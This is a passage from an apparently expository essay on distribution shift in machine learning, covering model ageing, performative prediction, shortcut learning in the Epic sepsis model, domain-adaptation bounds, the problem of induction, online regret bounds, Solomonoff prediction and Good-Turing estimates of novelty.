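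The 91% includes every pairing that declined, even slightly. Some errors rose gradually, some varied with the seasons, and some stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. On one dataset, a neural network predicted accurately for about a year before it began to fail, while the performance of a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed steady throughout.

Vela and colleagues conclude from contrasts like this one that changes in the data can trigger ageing but do not fully explain it, and that the causes should be corrected in the models. But if later cases came from a fixed distribution and were independent of the training data, a model's expected error could not depend on its age. So if error grows with age, either the distribution changed, or the first test cases were easier because they resembled the training data just before them, as today's weather resembles yesterday's.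 How much harm this does then depends on the choice of model. The experiment also does not distinguish a new mix of inputs from a new rule relating inputs to outputs, so the 91% figure does not measure how often rules change.

Newer studies also find that models age, but at very different speeds. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) finds that the gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated monthly kept widening. *Drift Happens* (2026) tests several kinds of network on data covering long periods in three fields. Networks that kept a general-purpose, pre-trained component fixed were less accurate at first than networks trained entirely on the task, but their accuracy declined more steadily.

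*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tracks how medical models from one American health system, MGB, perform over time on patients of another, Duke. A model fitted to a single year's records lost 11.5% of its performance in two years, while the paper's own method, designed to handle drift, lost 2.6%. A very cautious method lost only 1.8% in eight years, but it did so by relying less on everything that helped prediction, and its worst-case performance was the poorest of all. A model that declines slowly is therefore not necessarily a good one. The paper *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for detecting shifts, also warns that slow decline may go unnoticed until somebody revises the model.

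### The predictor changes its own world

In credit, fraud detection and health care, data shift with the economy, the law and the population. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) adds another cause, the decisions that people base on the models. Perdomo and colleagues named and formalized this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

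In their notation, θ stands for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases once that model is in use. The risk to minimise is then:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a case together with its outcome. In ordinary learning θ appears only in the loss, but in this setting it also determines the distribution the cases are drawn from, so nobody can collect the right test set before launching the model.

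*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a navigation app at the end of a concert. To put numbers on it, suppose 1,000 drivers leave by two roads. The north road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, and the south road takes 15 minutes plus one for every 50 cars. The drivers have always split evenly, so the records show 20 minutes for the north road and 25 for the south.

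An app trained on these records predicts 20 minutes on the north road and 25 on the south. The 600 drivers who use it all go north, and the other 400 split evenly as before. With 800 cars, the north road now takes 26 minutes, while the south road, with 200, takes 19. The app was wrong about both times and about which road is faster. Its makers retrain it on that evening's data, so at the next concert it sends its users south. The south road then takes 31 minutes and the north road takes 14. If they retrain after every concert, the app will keep alternating between these two errors.

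The app can make predictions that stay correct when drivers act on them. If it predicts 22.5 minutes for both roads and suggests the north road to 425 of its 600 users, 625 cars go north and 375 south, and both roads take exactly 22.5 minutes. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model **performatively stable**, meaning that it is the best model for the distribution it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A stable model may still do no good. The average journey here also took 22.5 minutes before the app existed.

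A stable model can do harm that does not appear in its own records. Perdomo's team describe a bank that charges risky borrowers a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a group of borrowers would default 10% of the time at the low rate and 30% at the high rate. The bank will be right whether it predicts 10% and charges the low rate or predicts 30% and charges the high rate. In the second case, its records will not show that fewer borrowers would have defaulted at the low rate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable model can be worse than the best one by any amount. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can always find, with a reasonable amount of data and computation, predictions that influence events and still match them, but that such predictions are not always desirable.

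Most of this is theory and worked examples rather than measurement. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that the basic theory assumes people respond to each model as if it were the first, but drivers who have sat in one jam may well ignore the app next time. The effect also depends on how many people use the app, and with six users instead of 600, its original predictions would have stayed almost exactly right.

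A prediction can also mislead when only one person or company acts on it. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) gives the example of a web shop that recommends a laptop to a customer looking for a laptop rucksack. Purchases of the two are correlated in the shop's records, but people buy the rucksack because they have a laptop, so this customer probably doesn't need another. The records show what people buy without a recommendation. Recommending a laptop is an intervention, which takes the shop outside the i.i.d. setting. Schölkopf proposes modeling causes as well as correlations.

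### The system learned a shortcut

Schölkopf also mentions vision systems that recognise cows reliably but may miss one standing on a beach. Suppose a program has to tell cows from camels, and in the training photographs 97% of the cows stand on grass and 97% of the camels on sand. A rule based only on the ground is wrong 3% of the time. If a rule based on the animal's shape is wrong 4% of the time, because some animals are half hidden, training will favour the ground rule, and so will a test set from the same source. On a beach where all the animals are cows, the ground rule gets every cow wrong, while the shape rule is still wrong only about 4% of the time.

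Researchers call the rule based on the ground a **shortcut**, meaning a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. The change in the data is only a covariate shift, because photographs of cows on sand have become more common but their correct label is the same. The error is so large because of the rule the program learned. Reweighting can help because 3% of the training cows stand on sand. If none did, the training data would give no reason to prefer shape to ground.

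Shortcuts may also explain why some drops in accuracy are hard to forecast. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that try to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels. The methods failed on datasets where a feature such as the background was strongly correlated with the category. When the researchers ran five of the methods on one category at a time, which removes that correlation, the failure disappeared.

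The most consequential example may be a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and others published an independent evaluation in 2021, and *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a review, gives their main results. The model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged developed it. Its AUC was 0.63, which means a random patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a random patient without it, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's performance was well short of what earlier reports had led hospitals to expect.

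*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that evaluations elsewhere gave anything from 0.47 to 0.83. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list three things that "may have contributed" to the poor results: the model did not transfer well between hospitals, its developers had judged it against labels that were not clinical, and it used antibiotics as a predictor. Nobody has measured how much each one contributed. The antibiotic predictor looks like a shortcut. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the orders are correlated with sepsis in the records, but a warning that depends on them comes too late to give the doctor much new information.

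In 2022 Epic released a second version, a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Epic had changed several things at once, so the gain doesn't show which of them had made the old version less accurate. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

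The new sepsis alarm's accuracy still depends on where it runs. When it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 26% of flagged patients in Oregon had sepsis, which occurred in 6.4% of the encounters studied there. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, sepsis occurred in 1.8%. If the Oregon alarm ran at MetroHealth with the same hit rate and false alarm rate, only about 8% of its warnings would be right. This is label shift, where sepsis looks the same but is less common. MetroHealth's own version reached 20% because it raised fewer false alarms. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or flood its staff with alarms.

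### A bound on the error in use

If a shift can do anything from nothing to total failure, one would like a limit on the damage. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the standard one. Write S for the training distribution (the "source"), T for the distribution in use (the "target"), and H for the class of rules that the training procedure can choose from. For every rule h in H:

error of h on T ≤ error of h on S + d(S, T) + λ

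The error on S is the familiar one, which a held-out test set estimates.

The distance d(S, T) measures how differently the two distributions look to rules of this class. Take any two rules in H and note how often they disagree on inputs from S and how often on inputs from T. The distance is the largest gap between these two rates that any pair of rules can produce. (Papers usually define it as twice this gap and write ½d in the bound.)

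The last term, λ, is the total error on the two distributions of h*, the rule in H for which that total is lowest. λ is small if a single rule in H could do well on both.

The proof takes three steps.

1. If h gets a case from T wrong, then either h* gets it wrong too, or h and h* disagree on it. So the error of h on T is at most the error of h* on T plus the rate at which the two disagree on T.
2. By the definition of the distance, they disagree on T at most d(S, T) more often than on S.
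3. If they disagree on a case from S, at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement on S is at most the error of h on S plus the error of h* on S.

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* forming λ.

The bound is often loose. When the share of the car company's photographs taken at night rises from one in ten to one in two, the rate at which two rules disagree can change by at most 40 points, and in a rich class of rules some pair will come close to that. The bound then allows an error of about 8.5% + 40% + λ, while the actual error is 22.5%. Miller and colleagues say that bounds of this kind allow wide swings in accuracy and do not predict the straight lines they found.

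Estimating the distance requires no labels, because one can check whether two rules disagree on a photograph without knowing what it shows. In practice, engineers train another program to tell old inputs from new ones. If it can't, the distance is probably small. Some methods then adjust the network until its internal descriptions of old and new inputs look alike. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that users of these methods typically assume λ is small, and that the methods can change it. For example, a network that describes day and night photographs identically may have discarded details it needed to name the cars.

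No amount of unlabelled data can reveal λ. Imagine a yes-or-no task and two possible futures with exactly the same inputs as the training data. The right answers stay the same in the first future and all flip in the second. If some rule in H fits the old answers perfectly, λ is 0 in the first future. It is 1 in the second, because any rule that is right about a case under one set of answers is wrong about it under the other. Since the inputs are identical, the distance is zero in both futures, and any other calculation that uses only the inputs must also give the same result for both. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows that λ can be avoided by replacing h* with the true labelling rules of S and T, but the new term also depends on the true answers in T. Google had the same difficulty in the winter of 2012–13. Its records showed a great many flu searches, and it took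 the CDC's reports from doctors to show that there was less flu than the searches suggested.

When λ is large, the company loses its guarantee, and any rule in H with a low error in training must have a high error in use, because every rule's total error on the two distributions is at least λ. If λ is 50% and the classifier gets 4% of its test photographs wrong, it will get at least 46% wrong after the change. Chollet's first step then holds as a theorem for any rule that stays fixed, and adding more of the old data to the training set cannot help. In a pure covariate shift, by contrast, one rule can be accurate on both distributions, and whether the system fails depends on whether training found that rule.

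## Whether any learner can do without the assumption

If the right answers change enough, any fixed rule that did well in training will fail. A program that keeps learning might recover, but learning requires something to stay the same, which philosophers knew long before anyone built a learning machine. People often confuse this requirement with the claim that learning requires i.i.d. data. That claim is false, because several guarantees hold for data that are neither independent nor identically distributed.

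### Why something has to stay the same

In 1748 David Hume asked why people should expect bread, which has nourished them so far, to nourish them tomorrow. They can't deduce this by logic, since a poisonous loaf involves no contradiction. They can infer it from experience only if they already assume that the future will resemble the past. Defending that assumption on the grounds that it has always worked is circular, because past success is evidence of future success only if the assumption is true. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) finds nearly the same principle in a standard working assumption of machine learning, that a rule which fits enough training examples will also fit unseen ones.

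Using the i.i.d. assumption to justify relying on a test score is circular. Spelda and Stritecky argue in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* that the assumption cannot justify expecting the same performance in use, because it is itself a generalisation from observed cases to unobserved ones.

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that "the future will resemble the past" is too vague to help even if it is true. Call an object "grue" if it is green and someone first examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. That evidence fits the forecast that an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green, but it also fits the forecast that the emerald will be grue, and therefore blue.

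An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined by then. Goodman argued that the date in this definition is no reason to prefer "green", because whether a word needs a date depends on which words you start with. He added the word "bleen", which swaps the two colors. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise", so the date would be in the definition of our word instead. A learner therefore also needs some prior leaning about which patterns will continue, which researchers call its inductive bias.

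David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem for this kind of learning, published in 1996, reduces the problem to counting. Suppose three switches, which have eight possible settings, control a lamp in some unknown way. Someone has tried five of the settings, and the lamp was on exactly when the first switch was up. Of the three untried settings, two have the first switch up and one has it down. Each could leave the lamp on or off, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of results for the untried settings.

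One learner bases its predictions on the first switch and predicts "on, on, off". Another predicts the opposite, "off, off, on". Any prediction for a single setting is correct in four of the eight completions, so both learners average 1.5 correct settings out of 3, the same as guessing. So does every other learner.

Held-out tests do not remove the need for assumptions. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert applies the theorem to cross-validation, which means choosing between methods by testing them on data left out of training. Averaged over all possible worlds, a scientist who picks the method with the best test results does no better on unseen cases than one who picks the method with the worst.

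The standard reply is that we can learn little about our world from an average over all worlds. Giving the eight completions equal weight means assuming that the five known settings carry no information about the other three. Suppose instead that the completion in which the first switch controls the lamp has probability one half, and the other seven share the rest equally. The trusting learner then gets 71% of the untried settings right on average, and the contrarian 29%. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the general point that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems arise in the real world and how well they match the learner's bias.

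Weighting all possibilities equally is also a strange assumption about the world, because nearly all of them have no pattern. For example, a lamp with 20 switches has about a million settings. Fewer than one in a thousand of the possible ways to wire it have a description at least ten bits shorter than a list of what the lamp does in every setting.

This is a good reply for an engineer, but it does not answer Hume, because the evidence that our world favours simple wirings comes from the past. Hume's problem hardly matters for Chollet's argument, though, because if nothing stayed the same, people could not learn either, and Chollet holds that they can. His argument needs a kind of change that humans can handle and language models cannot.

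### A guarantee for any sequence

Suppose 100 forecasters each predict every day whether it will rain, and a program uses their predictions to make its own for 10,000 days. Nobody assumes anything about the weather or about how the forecasters work. A method called Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in the 1990s, starts by giving each forecaster the same weight. Every day it follows one forecaster, chosen at random with probability proportional to weight. In the evening it checks whether it rained and multiplies each wrong forecaster's weight by 0.94.

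The program's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single forecaster. With T days and N forecasters, its expected regret is at most:

√( T ln N / 2 )

Here that is 152 mistakes in 10,000 days, or about 1.5 percentage points. If the best forecaster is wrong on 20% of days, the program will be wrong on at most about 21.5% of days, averaged over its own random choices. The bound holds for any sequence of weather, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the method but cannot foresee the random choices.

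To see why, write the factor 0.94 as exp(−η), with η about 0.06, and follow the total weight of all the forecasters.

1. The total starts at N. It ends at no less than the best forecaster's own weight, which is exp(−ηL*) if that forecaster made L* mistakes.
2. Each day the total shrinks by a factor equal to the average of exp(−η × loss), counting each forecaster by weight. Since a loss lies between 0 and 1, this factor is at most exp(−η × p + η²/8), where p is the program's chance of a mistake that day. The inequality is the one behind step 4 of the proof of Hoeffding's bound.
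3. So after T days the total is at most N × exp(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the program's expected number of mistakes.
4. Combining this with step 1 and taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and it then equals the bound.

Unlike Hoeffding's proof, this one needs no assumption about how the cases arise, because it averages over weights that the program set itself rather than over random draws of the cases.

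The program needs T in advance to set η. Spelda and Stritecky give a version for blended forecasts that doesn't need T. Its regret per round is at most 1.78 × √(ln N / n) after n rounds, or 3.8 points in the example. They follow the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who uses this result to reply to Hume. Schurz argues that learning from the past is optimal, and gives up on proving that it is reliable. Someone who weights every available method by its record will, in the long run, do at least as well as the best of them in any world. They would end up following a fortune-teller in a world where the fortune-teller outperforms the scientists.

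The guarantee in Schurz's reply is modest, though it is probably the most anyone can get without assumptions. If all 100 forecasters are wrong half the time, the program may be wrong 51.5% of the time and still meet its bound. The program also needs data each evening on whether it rained. Spelda and Stritecky concede that the argument needs adjusting where the true answers are unstable or unavailable. For example, a company that never learns which cars were in its customers' photographs has no record of past accuracy to use in weighting predictions.

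Hedge lets the weather change freely but compares the program with one forecaster for all 10,000 days. If one forecaster is good in wet years and another in dry years, no single one may be much good, and matching the best of them is then a low standard. A stricter standard is the best sequence of forecasters, with a limited number of switches from one to another. For 100 switches there are about 10^443 such sequences. One can treat each sequence as a forecaster in its own right and put their number into the same formula:

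| Switches allowed in 10,000 days | Most the regret can be, per 100 days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 63 |

No computer could keep 10^443 weights, but a method by Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth comes close to these bounds with only 100. Each day it moves a little weight from every forecaster to the others, so that none falls too low to recover. If the best forecaster changes every ten days, the guarantee is no better than tossing a coin, which gives an error of 50%. The program may still do better than its bound, but the more often the best forecaster changes, the weaker the guarantee any method can have.

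### New inputs under a fixed rule

A learner with low regret can still make many mistakes. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) asked under what conditions a learner's average error can fall to zero, whatever rule connects inputs to answers. He allowed the inputs to come from any process but kept the rule fixed, which excludes concept shift.

Hanneke's condition for success applies to a learner that stops learning after n labelled examples. However one sorts the possible inputs into separate kinds, inputs of kinds missing from the first n examples must make up a shrinking share of later inputs as n grows. Every stationary process meets this condition, and so do many that are not stationary. For example, suppose a learner receives 10 daylight photographs from a car park, then 100 night ones, then 1,000 daylight ones, and so on, each batch ten times as large as the last.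 The share of night photographs so far keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%, but the condition holds because the photographs come from only two sources.

For each process that meets the condition, some learner of this kind succeeds. However, Hanneke proved that no single one succeeds on all of these processes if the inputs can vary continuously. A single method can succeed on all of them if it keeps adjusting to the new inputs it receives, even without being told the answers. A developer choosing among methods that don't adjust would need to know something about the process in advance to pick the right one. Hanneke remarked that very few methods in common use kept adjusting in this way.

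A learner that is told the right answer after each prediction can cope with far more novelty. For example, suppose one species of bird appears in a garden for a day, another for the next two days, a third for the next four, and so on, and no species ever returns. After 1,023 days there have been ten species. A learner that hears each bird's name after guessing has made at most ten mistakes, one for each new species. If it stops learning then, it will name later birds correctly only by luck.

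If a new species came every day, even a learner that is told the answers would have no relevant past case to learn from. New kinds therefore have to turn up on a shrinking share of occasions. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, completed the theory for such learners and found a single method that succeeds whenever any method can. It is a variant of the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the answer of the most similar old one. The familiar version, which takes a vote among several neighbours, sometimes fails where this variant succeeds.

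These results fit Chollet's conclusion, which he limited to systems that stop learning. Hanneke required success on every conceivable rule, including those where the answer for a new kind has nothing to do with earlier answers, as is largely the case with bird names. But someone who has learned addition can add numbers they have never met. A frozen system can likewise cope with endless novelty if the rule it learned covers the new cases.

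The theory also assumes a limit on the loss from a single mistake. *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke, 2022) proves that, without this limit, learning every rule is possible only if the process produces finitely many different inputs. Simple memorisation is then enough, so the look-up table that was useless for naming new cars works as well as any other method.

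Hanneke proved that if there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process is learnable in this sense, however much data it gets. He concludes that we have to assume that learning is possible, which is close to Hume's position on induction.

### Rules that change in a predictable way

The Future Learning Collective complained that online learning makes no attempt to predict the future. A program like Hedge adjusts only after something has gone wrong. In the mathematical theory of prospective learning by De Silva and colleagues, a learner at time t has to choose a predictor for every later time at once: h_{t+1}, h_{t+2} and so on. The theory judges it by its prospective risk:

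R_t(h) = E[ long-run average of ℓ(h_s(x_s), y_s) over all s > t, given the data up to t ]

Their simplest example is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time on odd flips and 80% of the time on even ones. To a learner that ignores the time, about half the flips are heads. If it always predicts the same side, it will be wrong on 20% of one kind of flip and 80% of the other, or 50% overall. A learner that uses the time can predict tails on odd flips and heads on even ones, which lowers its error to 20%. It can reach that error rate without being told that the two biases mirror each other, but it needs more flips.

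If we record each odd flip as it falls and reverse each even flip, the new record is an ordinary i.i.d. sequence with 20% heads. Whether the coin changes therefore depends on how we describe the flips, much as whether an emerald changes depends on whether we describe it in terms of green or grue. The learner succeeds because its hypotheses include alternation.

In a second example, a process has two states and switches to the other one 90% of the time. Someone who knows the current state can predict the next one with an error of 10%, the state two steps ahead with an error of 18%, and the state ten steps ahead with an error of 45%. The error approaches 50% further into the future, so the best possible long-run average is 50%. De Silva and colleagues therefore also discount later errors, giving each step 0.9 times the weight of the one before. The best possible weighted average is then 35.7%,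 and a learner that estimates the switching probabilities from its data approaches it.

The last example lets the learner's prediction affect the next state, as in performative prediction. The plotted case doesn't test this effect, because the state switches with 90% probability whichever of the two predictions the learner makes.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which a learner's risk approaches the best possible. The process must belong to a finite family. The learner searches a growing collection of predictor sequences, which must come to include sequences nearly as good as the best possible. Finally, average losses on past data must approach long-run future losses for all the sequences in the collection at once. This last condition is Hume's principle in mathematical form. A sequence of predictors that has done well for long enough must go on doing well, though the data, and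 even the right answers, may change.

If a process repeats with a known period, the learner can treat each position in the cycle as a separate i.i.d. problem. The data it needs grows at most in proportion to the period, so a weekly cycle may need up to seven times as much data as no cycle. A pattern that repeats once a century would be learnable in theory but of little practical use.

De Silva and colleagues gave an ordinary neural network the time as an extra input. On an artificial task where the right answers reversed every 20 steps, its error fell to nearly zero, while three standard methods for handling data that changes over time did badly. They also asked two small language models to continue sequences of coin flips. Seeing more past flips did not help the models, even when the coin was i.i.d., so the result is weak evidence about how they handle change.

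The network's success depends on how it represents time. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) compared an encoding that used sines and cosines, which repeat, with one that used powers of t, which keep growing. The repeating encoding did best when two tasks alternated every ten steps. The growing one did poorly on those tasks but did best when the boundary between two classes climbed steadily, so that every step brought a new task. A developer who doesn't know what kind of change to expect has to guess which encoding to use, or give the network both and collect enough data to choose between them.

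Bai and colleagues also simulated an animal on a track of seven squares, with two feeding places three squares apart. Only one place had food at a time, and the location switched every ten steps. Each supply dwindled quickly, so the best plan was to leave while some food remained and arrive at the other place just as its supply appeared. A standard reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, did not find this plan. A version that accounted for future losses left a few steps too early, but it matched the best plan when it was also given a clock. Bai and colleagues call these results preliminary. The food also switched places at perfectly regular intervals, which makes a clock unusually helpful.

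Kording, one of the researchers behind the Future Learning Collective's proposal, describes a rat whose maze changes with droughts and predators. He models these changes with a separate law that gives the probability of each new state of the world, given the present one. He concedes that the maze and this law could be described together as a larger world whose rules never change, but he prefers to keep them separate because that makes it easier to think about what changes quickly and what changes slowly.

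### Any pattern that a program can compute

The theorem of De Silva and colleagues covers only a finite family of processes. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict every pattern that a computer program can generate. The method forecasts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s by taking a weighted average over all programs that calculate a probability for that digit from the earlier ones. A program of K bits starts with a weight of 2^(−K), so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. (No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.) After each digit, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that digit.

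Let p_t be the true probability that digit t is a 1, given the earlier digits, and m_t the forecast. If the shortest program that computes the true probabilities has K bits, then over the whole infinite future:

expected total of (m_t − p_t)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 × K

The reasoning starts like the proof for Hedge. The weighted average includes the true program, so it gives every sequence at least 2^(−K) times its true probability. If each forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual digit, this limits how far the forecaster's total score can fall below the true program's. A forecast that is off by some amount scores below the true program's, on average, by at least twice the square of that amount.

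If K is 100, the total is at most 35, so on average the forecast will be off by ten percentage points or more at most about 3,500 times, however long the sequence runs. The digits need not be independent or identically distributed. The source can alternate, drift or depend on its own history, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. Arbitrary changes do make the program longer, however. A program that switches between two coins on 100 arbitrary dates in 10,000 days has to contain the dates, which takes about 800 bits.

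A computer can at best approximate Solomonoff's method. Carrying it out exactly would require knowing what every program eventually computes, but some programs run forever without producing a result, and no general procedure can identify them all.

The method also has an inductive bias, because it favours short programs and a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a basic instruction for "grue", the hypothesis that emeralds are grue might be shorter than the hypothesis that they are green. Switching languages changes a program's length by no more than the length of a translator between them, but the translator can be arbitrarily long. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that a preference for simple rules is enough to learn from simple data, though this leaves open whether the data are simple.

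Solomonoff's bound requires only that the program that computes the probabilities stay fixed. A world that never repeats itself still counts as a single fixed source if some program describes how it changes. But the bound may be far too weak to be useful. Someone who makes one forecast a day for 82 years makes about 30,000 forecasts. If the shortest program for the source is longer than about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, the bound allows all of them to be completely wrong.

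## Meeting new cases when nothing has changed

A fixed distribution with many rare kinds of case can keep producing new ones for longer than anyone lives. So although every day probably brings something new, this does not show that the world has changed.

### How often a fixed source produces something new

Suppose a woman keeps a diary of every situation she deals with, and sorts them into kinds. After 10,000 entries she has 1,500 kinds, of which 1,200 have occurred exactly once. She wants to know how likely the next situation is to be of a new kind.

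The method for this goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of cases, which here is 1,200/10,000, or 12%.

To see why it works, suppose she has already written the next entry, making 10,001. The last entry is of a new kind exactly when its kind occurs only once among the 10,001. If the entries are exchangeable, the last one is as likely as any other to be a one-off. The probability of a new kind is therefore the expected share of one-offs among the 10,001 entries, and the share among the first 10,000 closely estimates it. For i.i.d. data, *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the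 distribution. With 10,000 entries, that means a typical error of less than one percentage point.

If she deals with ten situations a day, a 12% rate gives her at least one new kind of situation on 72% of days.

How fast the rate falls depends on the rare kinds. Suppose that, apart from a few very common kinds, the k-th most common kind has probability proportional to k^(−1.25). In this long tail, each rare kind hardly ever occurs, but together they make up a good share of all cases. By a theorem in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014), the number of kinds seen exactly once then grows as n^α, where α is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the rate of new kinds falls as n^0.8/n = n^(−0.2). With ten times as many entries, the rate falls only by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The share of observed kinds that have occurred only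 once gives an estimate of α, and in the diary this share is 1,200/1,500 = 0.8, which fits this tail.

| Cases seen | Chance that the next is of a new kind |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 7.6% |
| 1 million | 4.8% |
| 100 million | 1.9% |
| 1 billion | 1.2% |

If she kept the diary for 82 years, she would have about 300,000 entries and would still meet a new kind of situation on nearly half her days.

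Without a long tail, the rate of new kinds falls much faster. If there were about 4,700 equally common kinds, the rate would also be 12% after 10,000 entries, but it would be less than one in a billion after 100,000. She could tell from her diary which case she was in, because after 10,000 entries she would have seen about 4,150 kinds if they were equally common, instead of 1,500.

The 12% figure also depends on how she sorts her entries. Nearly every conversation is new if two count as the same kind only when every word matches, but almost none are new if "somebody wants something" is one kind. So a claim that people constantly face new things means little without a definition of what counts as the same thing.

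The estimate does not show that her world is stationary either, since a changing world also produces one-offs. To detect a change, she would have to check whether the old kinds still appear as often as before, and whether new kinds appear less often over time, as the table predicts.

### Training on everything

In the diary, the 1,500 kinds of situation account for 88% of the situations she meets, even though they are a vanishing share of the infinitely many kinds under the long tail. This is the problem with Chollet's point that practised tasks cover roughly none of the infinite space of possible tasks, because the share of cases covered matters more for reliability in life than the share of kinds.

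Chollet is still right that practice alone will not cover everything. Halving the rate of new kinds takes 32 times as much data, and cutting it from 12% to 1.2% takes 100,000 times as much. This part of his argument doesn't require the world to change, but it does require the system to fail on new kinds, and we can't use the Good-Turing estimate to predict whether it will.

A long tail also changes what a good learner does with its training data. Neural networks often give the recorded label for 95 to 100% of their training examples while getting only 50 to 80% of test cases right, so they must be fitting odd and mislabelled examples. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that this apparent fault can be necessary. In his definition, a learner memorises an example's label if it gives that label when the example is in the training set, but probably would not after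 training on all the others.

Suppose the car company's training set contains a single photograph of a Punto with its bonnet open, and nothing else like it. Such pictures might make up one in every n cases, where n is the size of the training set, or this one might never recur. One example isn't enough to tell which. Remembering the label will help with any similar pictures that turn up later, and does almost no harm if none do. The best policy is therefore to remember both sorts of example, even when the label is doubtful, as long as it is more likely to be right than any other.

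Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, where the k-th most common kind has probability proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 17% of later cases will belong to kinds missing from the training set. With ten equally common labels, a learner can guess a tenth of these new cases correctly, so even the best possible learner has an error of about 15%. A learner that ignores the examples that are the only ones of their kind has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

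Some direct evidence supports this. Feldman reports that in later work with Chiyuan Zhang, removing memorised examples from standard image collections significantly reduced accuracy. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual pictures, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the first made the network much less accurate on the second. Accuracy also falls when engineers train networks under privacy rules that prevent the networks from memorising individual labels. On one collection of digit images, a network trained under these rules was 82.7% accurate, against 92.8% for the same network without them.

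Feldman's theory assumes that the answers for many rare kinds cannot be worked out from the other kinds. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* calls it unclear how far such theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets. But if Feldman is even roughly right, any system that learned well from a long-tailed source would have memorised a great deal, so finding that a language model has done so is poor evidence that it can do nothing else.

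### Do networks only interpolate?

Neural networks do more than interpolate, on the usual definition of the term. People often claim that they only interpolate, meaning that they fill the gaps between their training cases, and Chollet's picture of a language model as a fitted curve suggests something similar.

On that definition, a new case is an interpolation if it lies inside the **convex hull** of the training data and an extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training cases, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

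Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about 100 dimensions, new cases almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. Suppose 1,000 cars are each described by 1,000 unrelated measurements. The next car has only a 0.2% chance of setting a new highest or lowest value on any given measurement, but an 86% chance of doing so on at least one of them. A single new high or low is enough to put it outside the hull, so even an ordinary car can fall outside.

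If points are spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, it takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d training cases before a new case is likely to fall inside their convex hull. With 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion cases, and the photographs in ImageNet have 150,528 dimensions.

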